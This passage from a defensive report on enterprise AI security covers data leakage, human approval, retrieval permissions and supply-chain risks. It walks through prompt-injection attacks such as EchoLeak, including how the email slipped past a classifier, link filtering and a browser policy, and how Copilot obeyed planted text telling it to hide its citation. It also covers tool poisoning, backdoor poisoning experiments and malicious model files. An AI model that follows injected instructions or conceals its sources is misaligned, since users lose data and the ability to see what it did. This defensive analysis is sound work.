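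Data can also leak through an approved address. Li and colleagues point out that an agent must send text to its model provider, usually over an encrypted connection that the company's monitoring tools cannot read. That text can include sensitive data. The provider would not normally pass it to an attacker, but code running in the sandbox might connect to the same provider using the attacker's account instead of the company's. A rule that checks only the address would allow both connections.

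Egress control has to cover internal addresses too. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation procedure, a server that refuses an agent's first request gives it an address for further instructions. A malicious server could give the address of a service inside the company's cloud network that issues credentials. The agent would send a request to that address, and error messages could leak details of the response to the attacker. The MCP guidance therefore recommends a proxy that blocks requests to internal destinations.

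### The cost of human approval

Almost all of this advice includes human approval, usually for whatever the other controls can't handle. But reviewers run short of time and attention as requests accumulate. If the accounts assistant prepares 200 payments a day and Priya spends 45 seconds on each, she spends two and a half hours a day checking payments, nearly all of them for genuine invoices. By the hundredth, she may be approving them without reading. Meta notes that a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

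If the company asks Priya only about payments over £10,000 and payments to new or changed accounts, she might have six to review a day. She could spend five minutes on each, including a call to the supplier on a number already on file, and still save two hours. She would see the forged Harlow payment because the account is new. She would not see a forged demand for early payment to Harlow's real account if the sum was below £10,000. RK recommends setting the threshold by how much harm an action could do rather than by how confident the model's output sounds.

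An approver's decision is only as good as the information on the screen. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, since "use the finance tool" could describe many different actions. For a payment, the screen should show the payee, the account and whether the account matches the register. The software should take those details from the tool call and the register. If the assistant writes the explanation itself, the planted text that changed the account number can also lead it to give a convincing reason for the change.

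A request for approval can easily leave out what the user needs to know. In the July version of MCP, a server can now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from that user's agent. But the maintainers' sample question, "Delete 3 files?", asks for a yes or no without naming the files, so a real user who received it would have little basis for a decision.

Step-up authorisation adds permission requests. The MCP guidance recommends that a server limit them by asking for related scopes together, so an agent that needs to prepare a payment might also receive permission to amend one. This saves Priya a click but gives the assistant access it may never use. But OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct ordinary work can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

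Some products now ask for approval less often. Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets Claude Code take many actions without asking, the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, sees this as a sign that the company trusts the feature. Meta is also studying whether oversight agents could take over some approvals, particularly for background work when nobody is there to answer. OpenAI accepts that a reviewing model can flag doubtful cases, but advises against relying on it alone to stop actions that must never happen automatically. For the accounts assistant, a model could separate routine payments from unusual ones, but a change to a supplier's bank account would still need a fixed rule or a person.

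## How does data leak through AI tools, and where can it be stopped?

An assistant that can only read documents and answer questions can still leak a company's data. It may show an employee something the employee has no right to read, or an outsider may trick it into sending data out. An employee can also paste data into a tool the company hasn't approved. These leaks take different routes, so a control that stops one may not stop the others.

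### Checking access before the model reads

Office assistants usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the context window. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

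A typical system prepares an index in advance by splitting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and looks for the closest passages. This comparison doesn't take into account who is asking, so the developer has to add a check.

At the manufacturing firm, Tom, a trainee in the accounts team, asks the staff assistant what his colleagues earn. The closest match is the October payroll file, which only payroll staff may open. If the index stores a list of permitted readers with each passage, the search can compare that list with Tom's groups:

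```
user: tom       groups: all-staff, accounts

passage                        readers          result
payroll_october, rows 1-20     payroll-staff    excluded
payroll_october, rows 21-40    payroll-staff    excluded
pay_dates_2026, page 1         all-staff        sent to model
salary_bands, page 2           all-staff        sent to model
```

The model receives the two permitted passages and answers with the pay dates and the published salary bands. Tom can rephrase his question as often as he likes, but the model can't reveal salaries that never entered its context window.

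A developer in a hurry might instead let the search run under an account that can read everything, and add a line to the system prompt: "Discuss individual salaries only with payroll staff." The model then receives all 40 salaries along with the instruction. It will probably refuse Tom's first question, but he could write that he is covering for Priya this week, and the model has no reliable way to check. He could also ask whether he earns less than the other trainees. The model might answer because the reply contains no salary, and a filter that looks for salary figures in the output would miss it for the same reason. The check at retrieval makes this disclosure impossible, while the instruction only makes it less likely.

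Applying the permissions during the search avoids two problems that arise when the software filters the results afterwards. If it picks the five closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, Tom may get no answer even though the sixth passage would have helped him. If it also displays a message that it has hidden three results for "redundancy plan", he can infer that such a plan probably exists.

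Permissions also change. If Priya leaves the payroll group on Monday and the index doesn't copy the new permissions until Friday, she can still retrieve salaries for four days. Checking the file server's current permissions at each question prevents this but makes answers somewhat slower. Copies are harder to control. If Priya had asked the assistant to summarise the payroll file and saved the summary in a shared folder, the summary would have taken on the folder's permissions, and Tom's next search could have found it.

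A retrieval check enforces the company's existing permissions, including any mistakes in them. For example, someone may have saved an old payroll file in a folder open to all staff. Without the assistant, an employee would have needed to know where to look, but with it, a vague question about pay could turn up the file. The company should look for such files before connecting the assistant. The check also doesn't limit access to what a task requires, so the company still needs credentials that do.

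### How EchoLeak got past Copilot's controls

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability that let an outsider steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Ravia and other researchers at Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot read only files the victim was allowed to read, so checking the user's permissions would not have stopped the attack.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public documents without reproducing it. The victim didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email covered many common workplace subjects, which made its retrieval more likely. Its instructions led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context window and build it into a web address.

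Copilot couldn't send email itself, so the researchers used images in its answers to leak data. When an answer includes an image stored on the attacker's server, the browser requests it from the address in the answer, and any secret in that address reaches the attacker without the victim clicking anything.

Microsoft had several controls in place. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the researchers got past it by writing the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train such classifiers on. The classifier's failure is consistent with the results Nasr and colleagues later obtained against filters.

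Once the email was in the context window, its untrusted text directed the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation."

Copilot also removed outside links from its answers before showing them to the user, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation that many chat tools use for formatting. Markdown also allows the address to be written separately from the link text, and Copilot did not remove links or images written that way. Unlike the classifier's failure, this was an ordinary programming error that developers could fix by making the software recognise more of Markdown's notation.

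The last barrier was the browser's content security policy, a list of sites from which a page may load images. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, so the browser would have blocked a direct request to it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's site. An earlier version of the attack used a SharePoint service in the same way, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. Egress control has the same weakness whenever an approved address will forward a request to an unapproved one.

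Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have alerted the victim to a strange email. The planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email, and it followed them. The victim would at most have noticed what looked like a broken image.

### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft began fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished the work on its own servers in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline. It published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim Security published its research. Microsoft's entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists the flaw as existing only in a hosted service, so customers had no patch to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

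Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content. They add, less firmly, that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. These changes close the routes that EchoLeak used but leave the model's underlying weakness in place. Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that the long-term solution is to fundamentally redesign how agents are built. Designs such as CaMeL are attempts at such a redesign.

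Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores are based on an attacker needing no account and no action by the victim.

Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have let a customer prevent the attack. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if the assistant never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest searching internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user explicitly asks. However, in their chart of defences, which is theoretical, they rate that default as insufficient to stop the final leak. One possible reason is that users sometimes ask about outside email. They give a better rating to strict limits on which addresses the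 browser may contact, though EchoLeak shows that this protection depends on every allowed address being safe.

### Related cases before and after

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a predecessor to EchoLeak, a Copilot vulnerability from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024.

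ShadowLeak, a vulnerability reported to OpenAI in June 2025 and fixed in early August, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have no record of it. A company has little control over such traffic, but it can decide whether employees may connect their mailboxes to the service.

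Similar problems continued in 2026. On 4 June, Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-42824. According to its one-sentence description, an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to disclose information over a network. The flaw affects the same product as EchoLeak and has the same outcome, but the description doesn't establish that the attack began with a planted email. Microsoft also disclosed another Copilot information leak, CVE-2026-26129, that required no action from customers. This saves customers work but leaves them dependent on the provider to find the flaw, repair it and tell them about it.

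### How data loss prevention works

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data in transit and blocks, redacts or reports it. Companies have long used it on email and file uploads, and they now apply it to the text employees send to AI tools. In Microsoft's 2026 survey of security leaders, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation*, 42% named preventing uploads of sensitive data to AI tools as a priority, more than chose any other control on AI use.

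The simplest method matches patterns. A UK National Insurance number has two letters, six digits and a final letter, so a payroll export with 40 employees should produce 40 matches. Payment card numbers also contain a check digit, calculated from the other digits, which lets the software reject about nine in ten random strings of digits. A salary of £31,400 has no such format, so pattern matching can't distinguish it from other amounts, such as the price of a van.

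Fingerprinting looks for copies of particular documents. The software might take every run of five consecutive words in a confidential contract, convert each run into a short code and store the codes. It then does the same with outgoing text and counts the matches. The sentence "Harlow Packaging will receive a seven per cent discount from January" has 11 words and therefore seven runs. Changing "receive" to "get" alters four runs and leaves three that still match. But "From January, Harlow gets 7% off" reveals the same fact and shares no run with the original.

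Classifiers are models trained to recognise kinds of text, such as contracts, medical notes or source code. They can recognise a contract even after someone has reworded it, but they are less useful for deciding whether its terms are secret, since a published contract and a confidential one may have nearly the same wording. Like the filters used against prompt injection, they also raise false alarms.

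Translation defeats fingerprints made from the original words and classifiers trained in only one language. Encoding also hides patterns. In Base64, a common way of representing data as text, the salary "31400" becomes "MzE0MDA=". DLP software can decode Base64, but it can't try every scheme an attacker might invent or reassemble a number that leaves in five separate requests. Reddy and Gujral recommend flagging long, random-looking strings, which often indicate encoded data, but a single salary is too short for that check to catch.

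Language models make the problem worse because they routinely rewrite text, which an employee trying to disguise a contract once had to do by hand. An employee who asks for a summary of the contract in French isn't hiding anything, but the summary may match none of the stored fingerprints. DLP therefore works best on text that nobody has transformed yet, such as a document on its way from an employee's laptop to the model.

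DLP software must also be somewhere the data passes through. In EchoLeak, the data travelled inside a request for an image, which a product that inspects only email and attachments would miss. In ShadowLeak, the data never passed through the company's equipment. DLP is therefore much better at catching Tom when he pastes a payroll export by mistake than at catching an attacker who can choose the wording and the route.

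### How companies find shadow AI

DLP can't inspect text in a tool the company doesn't monitor. Microsoft (2026) argues that shadow AI adds to the long-standing danger of unapproved software because agents can inherit an employee's permissions and produce output at scale. An unapproved agent may also run code from an unknown source, a separate risk from data exposure.

Security teams look for unapproved AI tools in several kinds of record. Network logs list the sites each device has contacted, which the team can compare with a list of known AI services. The company's login system records the permissions employees give to outside applications through OAuth. If a clerk has let a meeting summariser read their calendar and mailbox, that permission will appear there, and an administrator can revoke it.

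A managed browser can report which extensions employees have installed, including AI writing aids that read every page. The company can also install its own extension that identifies the AI site, the account in use and sometimes the text an employee pastes. Endpoint software lists the programs on a laptop, so it can find a coding agent or a local model that contacts no AI service.

| Method | Typical find | What it misses |
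|---|---|---|
| Network logs | A laptop that contacts a public chatbot every day | Phones on mobile data, AI features inside approved software, and usually which account the employee used |
| Application grants | A meeting summariser with access to company mail | Tools that employees paste text into, and accounts under personal email addresses |
| Browser extensions | Invoices pasted into a personal chatbot account | Other browsers, desktop programs and agents that run from a command line |
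| Endpoint software | An agent or local model on a company laptop | Personal devices, agents hosted elsewhere, and often what happens inside a web page |

A clerk who photographs an invoice with a personal phone and sends the picture to a chatbot avoids all four methods. This may be common. In Microsoft's survey, the figure for employees using personal devices to reach generative AI for work rose from 48% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Many companies also don't audit for unsanctioned AI use. Help Net Security's *Average global data breach cost now $4.44 million* (2025) reports from IBM's research that only 34% of breached organisations with an AI policy did so.

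### How common shadow AI is

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, published in February 2026, states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned AI agents for work. Its footnote attributes the figure to a survey that a research agency carried out for Microsoft in July and August 2025. But the agency questioned 1,725 security leaders at organisations with at least 500 employees, not employees in general, and the 29% doesn't appear in the published survey report. A Microsoft news page nevertheless describes the figure as self-reported by employees.

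The 29% is therefore weak evidence of how many employees use such agents. If it is the leaders' estimate, they were guessing at behaviour that employees may be hiding from them. The figures on personal devices have a similar problem, because they are labelled as shares of employees but security leaders gave the answers. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since *Cyber Pulse* promotes Agent 365, its product for registering and controlling agents.

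Surveys of workers produce a higher number. Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index, which the security survey cites, found that more than 70% of knowledge workers were bringing their own AI tools to work. But that figure covers chatbots as well as agents, and some of those workers may have had permission.

IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study examines shadow AI in organisations that have suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. The 2025 edition found that 20% of the organisations had a breach involving shadow AI (IBM, 2025). The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that shadow AI played a part in 43% of security incidents in the 2026 edition, more than double the previous year's share, and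 that the average cost of those breaches also rose. More than two-thirds of organisations had no governance process to limit shadow AI.

The increase is large enough that growing use probably explains some of it. Better detection could also explain some, because a company that starts looking for unapproved tools will find them in incidents where it would previously have missed them. Every organisation in the study had a breach, so the 43% does not estimate the risk for an average company.

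### Why the cost figures do not establish cause

The best-known figure is from the 2025 edition, which found that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with high shadow AI use than at those with little or none. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports a smaller figure from the same edition, with shadow AI incidents adding $200,000. The gap suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which groups the analysts compare.

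Neither figure shows how much a company would save by eliminating shadow AI. Suppose a breach costs $6 million at a large company and $4 million at a small one, whether or not anyone uses an unapproved tool. If 40 of 60 companies with high shadow AI use are large, but only 20 of 60 with low use are, the average breach costs $5.33 million in the first group and $4.67 million in the second. The difference of about $670,000 comes entirely from company size.

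Besides company size, poor security in general could also explain why some companies have both more unapproved tools and more expensive breaches. A costly breach could also lead a company to find more shadow AI, because it brings in investigators who search for longer. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* notes more generally that the 2026 edition measures each cost factor in isolation and doesn't establish causation.

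Shadow AI can still raise the cost of a breach. If a clerk pastes supplier records into a personal account, the company may need longer to find out what has leaked, and it has no contract with the provider that would let it demand deletion. The surveys can't separate that effect from the others.

### Blocking tools or offering an approved one

*Cyber Pulse* advises companies to block unauthorised tools and offer approved ones. A security chief in healthcare told Microsoft's researchers that their team does this, expanding the approved selection and steering staff towards it. Blocking is quick, and it is reasonable for a service with unacceptable terms or for staff who handle patient records. But a network block covers only the company's network. An accounts clerk with a month of invoices to reconcile and no good tool may move the work to a phone, where the security team has no records. OpenAI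 similarly warns about controls that obstruct ordinary work.

An approved tool removes much of the motive for using unapproved ones. The company can sign a contract that limits how long the provider keeps data and whether it trains models on it, and can require employees to log in with company accounts. But the tool has to be good enough for their work, or they will return to the one they prefer. Approved tools can also leak data. Copilot was an approved product when EchoLeak affected it, and an assistant without retrieval checks can expose salaries much faster than an employee could by pasting them into a chatbot.

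None of these surveys tests whether offering an approved tool reduces unapproved use. A company could test this fairly easily by introducing the tool in a randomly chosen half of its departments and using logs to compare how often each half contacts outside AI services. The logs would miss use on personal phones, so an anonymous questionnaire would also help.

The evidence favours offering a good tool first and then blocking the services that remain a serious concern. Short of blocking an unapproved site, the company can show a warning when employees open it, or let them use it but stop them from uploading files. A warning that names the approved alternative is more helpful than a blank error page.

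### Is inspecting prompts surveillance of staff?

Inspecting prompts is a form of surveillance, even when its purpose is data protection. An employee might ask a chatbot how to request leave for a medical procedure, or whether a manager's behaviour counts as harassment. Web logs would show only that the employee visited a chatbot, but anyone inspecting the prompt would learn what is worrying them. Some security teams want to monitor people as well as data. In Microsoft's survey, 37% of leaders gave priority to detecting unusual activity and identifying "risky users".

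Employers also have a serious case for inspection. They already scan email for customer records, and customers whose data leaks have as much claim to privacy as the employee who pasted it. Without inspection, a company can't warn Tom that his spreadsheet contains National Insurance numbers. It also can't investigate an attack properly without the kind of logs David C recommends. Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts too, with privacy protections.

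Those two purposes require different data. To stop an accidental upload, software on Tom's laptop can check the text before it leaves, show him a warning and record only that it found 40 National Insurance numbers on the way to a chatbot, so nobody needs to read his question. To investigate an attack on the accounts assistant, the company needs the full text, but that assistant handles invoices, and employees have little reason to send it medical questions. A general staff chatbot is a harder case, because the same log could contain both an injected instruction and a private grievance.

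A store of complete prompts is also a target, because anyone who breaks into it can read all the contracts, salaries and personal troubles it contains. The company can reduce the danger by deleting logs after a few weeks and requiring two people to approve access to an individual's prompts. European Union data protection law also requires a legal basis for processing this data and limits it to what is necessary for the purpose.

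Employees should know what the company records and whether managers can use it to judge their work. If prompts turn up in performance reviews, staff will have a good reason to use their own phones, and the company will no longer see the data it was trying to protect.

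## What can runtime controls do about a compromised model, tool or package?

The payment rule and the retrieval check both rely on the software around them working as its developers intended, which a compromised component can prevent. If the accounts assistant's harness loads a library that an attacker has altered, the attacker's code runs on the company's machine with the harness's credentials, and the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model.

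An AI system usually includes several kinds of component from other people:

| Component | Example in the accounts assistant | What a compromise could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A downloaded model that sorts invoices by type | Run code when the harness loads the file, or misbehave on a trigger |
| Dataset | Labelled invoices for training that model further | Teach the model the trigger |
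| Software library | The package that sends requests to model providers | Steal passwords from the machine |
| MCP server | The invoice-lookup connector | Add hidden instructions, or copy each record |
| Agent skill | A package of instructions and scripts for reconciling accounts | Mislead the model, or run harmful code |
| Hosted model | The main model, on the provider's servers | Change its behaviour without notice |

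### Model files that run code

Many model files contain instructions as well as numerical weights. They use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call nearly any Python function. Developers use this to rebuild complicated models, but an attacker can use it to run a system command as soon as the harness loads the file. A prompt filter has nothing to inspect at that point because the assistant has not yet received a prompt.

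The most thorough remedy is a format without such instructions. Safetensors, released in 2022 by Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, stores only weights. But in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The lower figure covers only new repositories, so publishers may be moving away from pickle while many older files remain in use.

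A company that needs a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, made one its default in November 2024. However, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the 1,426 repositories they checked had a model that this loader could not open, and some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models work. Attackers may also get past the restriction, and Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) describe in *ShadowPickle* what they believe is the first attack to do so.

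A format that stores data instead of code can also be unsafe if the software uses that data to rebuild a whole model. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in loading methods advertised as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each flaw let a model file run an attacker's code.

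### How well scanners find malicious files

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can often use an unlisted function with the same effect, or package the file in a way the scanner can't open. *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a 2025 study of such evasions, identified 22 ways for software to load a pickle file and reported that scanners entirely missed attacks through 19 of them.

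*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, a system that loads and runs each model on a test machine, records its requests to the operating system, and compares them with 195 harmful patterns. One pattern is reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address. Among 145,000 models from three public sites, ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One of these, which gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine, had been available for three days and downloaded 108 times.

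Four existing scanners detected 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of those 41 models. These percentages exclude malicious models that ModelShield itself missed, and it may have missed many. In a separate test on 84 malicious files, it missed 37. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything it counted as harmful (some only printed a message), and nine needed software or Windows functions that the test machine lacked. An attacker could also avoid detection by writing code that stays inactive until it reaches a particular company's network.

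ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files in that test. ModelAudit, the scanner that found 93% of the malicious models, wrongly flagged 91 of the harmless files, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 16. At PickleScan's rate, scanning 10,000 Hugging Face models would raise more than 600 false alarms to find about four malicious models. Prompt filters have the same problem when attacks are rare.

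These checks all happen before the company uses the model. At runtime, a sandbox and strict egress control can limit the damage from a compromised file that passed the checks, unless its code waits until the assistant is working and then misuses a connection the assistant needs.

### Models trained to misbehave

Converting a file to Safetensors removes any code but leaves the weights unchanged, and the weights can contain a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can create the backdoor by planting examples in the training data (data poisoning).

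*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports the largest poisoning experiments to date. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers counted the backdoor as working if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish while its other output stayed normal.

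The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

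The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

These results don't show that 250 documents could compromise a leading commercial model. The models tested were much smaller. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a similar number of documents could teach an agent something more complicated, such as changing a bank account number, or whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

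A company has few ways to find a backdoor before using a model. It can inspect its own fine-tuning data, but it usually can't see the training data of a model it downloads. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger that activates the backdoor. A digital signature can confirm who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the publisher may have signed a model without knowing it had a backdoor.

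Rules outside the model are more useful here, because the payment rule blocks payment to the attacker's bank account whether a trigger or a prompt injection led the model to propose it. But if the trigger instead made the model rate one supplier's bids slightly higher, each answer would look reasonable and no forbidden action would take place, so both the earlier tests and the runtime rules would probably miss it.

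### Tools with hidden instructions

An agent can receive an attacker's instructions before it uses any tool. In a tool-poisoning attack, the attacker adds instructions to a tool description, which the harness puts in the context window. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, explains that the agent treats the whole description as a true account of how the tool works. For example, a currency converter's description might state that every payment requires sending a copy of the invoice to an "archive" tool. The agent could follow that instruction without using the converter.

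A person reviewing the tool may not see the hidden text. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes instructions made of invisible characters and instructions placed in the descriptions of a tool's individual arguments. Before approving a tool, a company can use software that displays all of this text and flags invisible characters. The company should also test its agents against attacks written specifically for tool descriptions. When *MCPTox* moved attack texts written for ordinary content into tool descriptions, their success rate dropped sharply, so a test using only those texts could make an agent look safer than it is.

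An MCP server can also give a tool different instructions after it passes review, because MCP has no built-in way to lock a tool description to the approved version. *ETDI* (2025) proposes tool definitions that let software verify where they came from and whether they have been altered. This would also address fake tools that copy a trusted product's name and description. Without such a standard, the harness can store a hash (a short code that changes if the text does) of each approved description. If the current description no longer matches its hash, the harness can disable the tool until someone reviews it again.

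A matching hash shows only that the description hasn't changed. The operator of the invoice-lookup connector could leave the description alone and change the server's code to return false bank details. The company can keep the server on a reviewed version only if it runs the server itself.

The payment rule would still reject the false bank details, but it wouldn't stop the server's operator from copying the invoice numbers and supplier names that the assistant sends with each lookup. The company can limit that loss only by sending less data to the server.

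### How many agent skills are malicious

An agent skill is a package that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It contains a file of instructions and often includes scripts. A malicious skill can therefore attack through the instructions the model reads, the scripts the machine runs, or both.

Surveys of public skill marketplaces give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covers 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports that 26.1% of them had at least one vulnerability, and that skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have one. But a vulnerability may be unintentional, and only 5.2% of the skills had a high-severity finding.

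Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a later survey that identified 157 among 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%. *Technical Report* (2026), a smaller analysis, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, which would be about 1.9% if each payload was in a different skill. The rate can be much higher in a single marketplace. *SKILLLITE* also cites Cisco's finding that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace, roughly 20% of its listings.

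These estimates could be too high or too low. *Context Matters* (2026) cautions that a high share of flagged skills could mean many malicious skills or many false alarms. *Agent Skills in the Wild* may have undercounted malicious skills because it excluded 7,353 listings whose source had disappeared, and marketplaces are more likely to have removed malicious skills than harmless ones.

ClawHub scans skills after publication with a malware-checking service and a language model that reads the code. But *Technical Report* found at least eight confirmed malicious skills still available there when the report was published. It also notes that conventional malware scanners often miss skills that attack through planted instructions. A company can keep its own reviewed copy of each skill and run its scripts in a sandbox. If the skill's instructions still mislead the agent, the company has to rely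 on the same tool-call rules it uses against prompt injection.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives software a single way to call models from many providers. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole credentials.

In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's maintainers say they believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their automated build. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the build fetched a compromised release. Every stage of the build shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing packages, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly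 to PyPI.

The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) reports in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the first version's malicious code ran only if a program imported the file containing it, but installing the second version was enough to run the code.

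A mistake in the malware exposed the attack quickly. At FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, an MCP plugin inside a code editor installed LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious file ran whenever Python started, and each run started another copy of Python, which ran the file again. The copies multiplied until the machine crashed. An engineer investigated with Claude Code's help, and FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI.

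Sources differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, which would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes. LiteLLM's normal rate, across all versions, is about 1,700 a minute.

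### What would have stopped the malware

Neither a prompt filter nor a policy engine inside the harness would have helped, because the malware ran without any prompt and could contact other systems directly. If it had stolen a credential for the payment system, the attackers could have tried to make payments without using the assistant. The payment rule would still protect the company if the payment system itself enforced it.

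Strict egress control would probably have blocked the upload, and keeping credentials in a separate process would have left less to steal. But the program that controls an AI system's traffic can itself be compromised. LiteLLM, which contained the malicious code, also works as a gateway between a company's applications and its model providers.

Companies could also have avoided installing the malicious versions. Those that used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image used fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations had no fixed version and fetched the latest. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the version and a hash of every package so that the installer refuses a file that has changed.

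A lock file stops protecting a company once it updates to a malicious version and locks that. PyPI also suggests a cooldown, such as refusing any release less than three days old. This would have blocked LiteLLM's malicious versions and a similar attack on the package telnyx, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. Urgent security fixes need an exception. Cooldowns also work only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware because it had a bug, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

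Signatures and publishing records can help identify a release that didn't come from the usual process. The malicious LiteLLM version had no matching release in the project's public code repository. LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images, and PyPI offers attestations, which are records of how a package was published. A signature is useful only if the attacker can't produce it. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key beside its publishing passwords, the attackers could have stolen both.

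A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a system, including those that other packages bring in. It would have let a company find affected machines quickly, though it would not have blocked the malware. Many developers may not have known they used LiteLLM, as with the plugin at FutureSearch. Companies without an inventory had to search their build records, and LiteLLM published scripts to help. For an AI system, the inventory should also list models, datasets, tool descriptions and skills.

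### When the provider changes the model

A company can keep a fixed copy of a model it downloads, but the accounts assistant's main model runs on the provider's servers. The provider may train it further, change its hidden instructions or store its weights less precisely to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) found that some services running a publicly available model gave outputs further from the original model's than those of a different model. A change can be harmless or even improve the model, but it can make the assistant more vulnerable to an attack it used to resist.

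A company can detect a change in a model by tracking the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which some providers return with their answers. Suppose the company sends the same short prompt 50 times, and the model gives the word "due" an average probability of 0.62. Individual values normally vary between 0.60 and 0.64, even if nobody has changed the model. If the company repeats the test a month later and the average is 0.55, the model or the software running it has probably changed.

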